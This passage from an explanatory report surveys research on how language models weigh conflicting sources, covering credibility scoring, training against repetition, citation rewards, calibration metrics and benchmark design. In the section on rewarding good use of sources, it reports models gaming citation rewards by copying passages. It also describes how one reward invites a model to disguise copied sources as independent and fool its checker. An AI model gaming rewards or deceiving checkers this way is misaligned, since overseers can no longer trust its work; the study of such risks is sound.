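To test this, the researchers gave models four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. "Perfect scores" means the researchers told the system which article was false.

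| Input and method | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good passages | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| False article added | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| False article added, CrAM with perfect scores | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| False article added, documents that GPT-3.5 scored low removed | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| False article added, CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |

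With perfect scores, CrAM almost undoes the damage from the false article, but so would deleting the article, as the first row shows. CrAM is more useful when the scores are uncertain, because a good document with a low score can keep some influence. With uncertain scores, it beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across the three models and two sets of questions.

The rescaling in step 2 always gives the lowest-scoring document a 0, however good it is, which could cause trouble in a real dispute. If a system scored IARC's report on aspartame at 9 out of 10 and JECFA's at 10, and retrieved nothing else, the chosen heads would give IARC's report no weight. Dividing each score by 10 would avoid this, though Deng and colleagues didn't test that version.

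### Telling the model about the publisher

A score leaves out the reasons for trusting or distrusting a source. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), compared scores with short written descriptions of each publisher. The descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. To build their dataset, CONFACT, the researchers searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged, and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among the top ten results.

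The researchers used this information at three stages. During retrieval, they removed pages from publishers with poor ratings. During ranking, they added a multiple of the publisher's credibility score to each passage's relevance score. At the answer stage, they placed the description beside each passage and let the model determine how to use it.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because 486 of the 611 claims were false. A program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, about as often as the best systems in the study. The table therefore gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts performance on true and false claims equally. Always answering "no" would score 44.

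| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No publisher information | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Poorly rated publishers removed | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Credibility added to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Description beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| No publisher information, model reasons first | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Description beside each passage, model reasons first | 68.3 | 73.9 |

Publisher descriptions helped most at the answer stage, but only by about two points, and they added nothing for Llama 3.1 once it reasoned before answering. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain for that model, but comparing each method with and without descriptions gives about four points at most. Ranking by credibility made the answers worse, probably because reputable publishers' pages often lacked the relevant evidence. The results didn't clearly improve when a language model wrote descriptions for publishers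 that the website didn't cover.

The human annotators found the task hard too. Of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable, they rated about 70% as trustworthy. A description of the publisher may also help little in many scientific disputes. For example, the WHO runs IARC and, jointly with the Food and Agriculture Organization, JECFA, so a note about the WHO wouldn't help a reader choose between them when they disagree.

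### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues, whose models trusted a claim more when it appeared twice, tried to train this habit away. They began with two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. One copy, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, learned to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. Training minimised this quantity, known as a loss:

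loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. At the start of training, the student gives the same probabilities when nothing is repeated, so the first term is zero. If repeating B's table makes the student give B 90%, D in the second term is 0.75 and the loss is 0.60. Training pushes the student back towards 60% and 40%, and the first term stops it from getting there by forgetting its preferences among sources.

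The student model practised on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables from newspapers and named people. The researchers then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, which it hadn't seen in training, and averaged the results over seven training runs. Before training, repeating a table with no named source shifted the model's preference away from a government table by 45.9 percentage points. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, or 79.2% smaller. Training also weakened the model's preference for the government table when nothing was repeated, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so about 72.5% of that preference remained.

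These results come from training combined with an instruction to consider credibility, so they can't be attributed to training alone. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, good or bad. A more serious gap is that the repeated tables were exact copies. Nobody has shown that the student would still give extra weight to a second laboratory that reached the same result with its own experiment. A model that learned to ignore all agreement between sources would do well on this test, even though it would be a poor assistant.

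### Rewarding good use of sources

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and trains it to produce more of whatever scores well. Developers of research assistants already use it to reward citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 20% of the total reward on citation quality. *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 15% on it, and checks whether each reference leads to something the model retrieved and whether that text supports the claim. On those two checks, a faithful citation of a poor blog scores as well as one of a careful review.

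Models can also raise such scores without improving. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models rewarded for well-supported sentences learned to copy passages instead of writing their own. Their rewards rose, but two judge models that compared whole answers did not prefer any of the trained models to the original.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, come closest to rewarding source judgement itself. They first examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check for correctness. In a third of them, the several pages cited for the main claim all traced back to too few separate origins, usually one. The researchers then trained a small model to put answers through up to six checks:

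1. The main claim cites a retrieved document on the right subject.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Their support comes from at least two separate origins, such as different experiments or interviews.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer mentions it.
5. The answer doesn't overstate an agreement, or, if there is a conflict, it attributes each position to its source.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer sensibly weighs the sources' authority, how recent they are and whether they contradict themselves.

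An answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it fails none, and its reward is (grade − 1)/6. The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from documents that another system had already retrieved. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded answers to 512 questions, and the average grade rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after it. The share of answers with a grade of 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%.

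Much of this improvement was in meeting a basic requirement. Before training, 186 answers failed the first check, which usually means the main claim had no valid citation. After training, only 20 did. The average grade among answers that passed this check rose from 3.9 to 4.3. The share that passed every check rose only from 5% to 10%.

The reward also gives the model an incentive to deceive. If everything the system retrieved comes from one press release, an honest answer can't get past the third check, so its reward can't exceed 0.33. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the "honest ceiling". The model could exceed it only by making copies look independent and fooling the checker, and the researchers treat grades above it as a warning sign. A better reward might give full marks to an answer that says it found only one source. The current reward gives no credit for being correct, and the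 researchers recommend using it alongside a check for correctness.

### Calibration and discrimination

To test whether this training works, developers can have the model assign each claim a probability of being true, then check these probabilities against which claims turn out to be true. General quality ratings are inadequate because they can miss poor sourcing. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), answers that relied on untrustworthy sources were no worse than others on fluency, topic or scope.

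Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. The tester groups claims by the model's confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = the sum over all groups of (the group's share of claims) × |average confidence − share that held|

Suppose a model gives each of 50 claims from sources it trusts a 90% chance of being true, and 40 of them are true. It gives each of another 50 claims, from sources it trusts less, a 60% chance, and 35 of those are true. The shares of true claims are 80% and 70%, each 10 percentage points away from the model's estimate, so the calibration error is 0.10.

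The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, looks at claims one at a time. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For this model it is:

(40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 35 × 0.4² + 15 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.195

Now suppose the model rates every claim at 75%. Since 75 of the 100 claims hold, its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score also improves, to 0.1875, although the model no longer distinguishes between sources. A model that rated the two groups at 80% and 70% would have an even better Brier score.

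| Ratings | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 75% for every claim | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 70% | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen claim that held was rated higher than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. A test of source judgement needs this measure as well as calibration, because otherwise a model that trusts everyone equally could get an excellent result. The Brier score reflects both, but in this example telling the sources apart lowers it by only 0.0025, while miscalibration raises it by 0.01.

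*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) found something similar in real systems when it compared ways of estimating a model's confidence on questions about medical images. On one dataset, with a guaranteed limit on errors, the tester could accept 7.6% of answers using the method with the lowest calibration error, and 11.5% using simpler methods whose scores weren't probabilities.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points out that measuring calibration requires predictions and defined outcomes across many cases. Judges can't measure it by deciding whether an answer sounds suitably cautious. With 50 claims in each group, a difference between 80% and 70% could easily be luck. A tester would need about 290 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance.

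### A test in four parts

Each experiment so far covers only part of the problem. A fuller test could use scientific disputes that later evidence has settled. For each dispute, the tester would choose a date before it was settled, give the model only documents from before that date, and ask how likely each claim was to hold up. Cases could include continental drift in 1950 and vitamin C as a cancer treatment before the controlled trials.

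The tester should choose the disputes by a fixed rule, such as including every open question listed in a field's reviews for a given year. A test built from famous cases in which the outsiders were right would overrate contrarian models. Suppose that 5% of established claims eventually fail, but half of those in the test do. A model that gave every claim a 50% chance of failing would be perfectly calibrated on the test but far too sceptical in use.

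Another part of the test would swap credentials, both where they carry information and where they don't. The right answers can come from the two invented laboratories described earlier in this report. Given only an abstract and each laboratory's record, the model should give the careful laboratory's result an 80% chance of being true and the careless one's 40%. If it also learns that an auditor has removed 20 of the careless laboratory's 24 false reports, leaving the same number as the careful laboratory has, it should give both 80%. A model that ignores names would fail the first version, and one that always defers to them would fail the second. The score would be the distance between the model's answer and the right probability, which is more informative than a flip rate.

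A test can use the same laboratories to check whether a model recognises copies. If three careless laboratories independently report the same effect, the probability that it is real is 83%, but it stays at 40% if all three write-ups describe one laboratory's report. The copies should differ in wording, and some of the independent reports should sound alike, so that the model has to work out where each result came from.

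Planted documents can be easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter identified 90% of their early planted documents with no false alarms. They then matched each document to the style of the pages around it, and the rule stopped working.

The last part would compare a model's confidence with that of specialists. For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from three IPCC reports, whose authors label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them for 300 of the sentences. GPT-4 got 47% right after seeing four examples, compared with 36% for three people who weren't climate experts. The models tended to put too much confidence in claims that the IPCC had labelled low or medium confidence.

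A follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), added 1,053 of IARC's cancer classifications. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models on the climate sentences, at 48.7%. Letting a related model reason for longer made it more overconfident. A much smaller program trained on the other ClimateX sentences scored 53.7%. That program is unlikely to have learned much climate science, so the wording or topic of a sentence probably reveals part of the answer.

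*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a useful variation in which models receive a climate claim with increasing amounts of the evidence behind it, and a user then objects, for instance by saying that "multiple researchers" consider the evidence limited. An appeal to unnamed researchers is weak evidence compared with a full assessment, so a good model should hardly change its rating.

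### Who writes the answer key?

If experts write a test's answers, the test rewards agreement with them. A model with a perfect score on ClimateX would be an excellent guide to what IPCC authors believe, which is useful because assistants often have to report this. But the score wouldn't measure whether the model would notice when those experts were wrong, and a developer who trained a model on ClimateX would be teaching it to defer to consensus without having argued that it should.

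Other tests and methods also build in views described earlier in this report. The benchmark of Yao and colleagues takes its answers from links and popularity, so it favours standing. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model to rate .gov sites and the CDC, but not blogs, as highly credible. A model that distrusted the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism would be breaking those instructions. *CrEst* (2025), like RA-RAG, estimates credibility from how well documents agree, so documents that shared a mistake would look reliable.

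Settled disputes avoid much of this, because the answer comes from evidence that the experts of the time didn't have. How much they avoid depends on what settled the dispute. Anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is an eclipse in 2130, and satellites can now measure the movement of continents. A controlled trial still requires some trust in the people who ran it, and using IARC's 2012 decision on diesel exhaust to grade its 1988 decision would bring the circularity back. Disputes that reach a clear end may also differ from those that don't, so success on them would be only indirect evidence that a model can judge a small, uncertain risk like the one from aspartame.

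Leaked answers are a harder problem in practice. A tester can remove later documents from the model's input, but not from its training data. Any current model has learned that continents move, and an instruction to answer as if it were 1950 won't remove that knowledge. The first ClimateX study may show such leakage. On the IPCC report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended, the model's average rating rose by 0.44 of a level for each one-level rise in the experts' rating. On the two later reports, it rose by only 0.19. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the earlier report, though they note that the reports also cover different topics.

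Web search can leak answers too. In the follow-up study, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%. The model may have found the correct labels online, because the IPCC's reports are on the web and print the confidence label in brackets right after each sentence. Lacombe and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning.

The cleanest solution is to ask the model about results that don't exist yet. A tester could take studies that other laboratories are about to repeat, record the model's estimate of how likely each one is to replicate, and wait for the results. Neither the training data nor the web would contain the outcomes, and specialists' opinions wouldn't decide the score. But hundreds of suitable replications could take years to finish. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so the results would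 be more useful for choosing a training method than for judging the assistant people were using.
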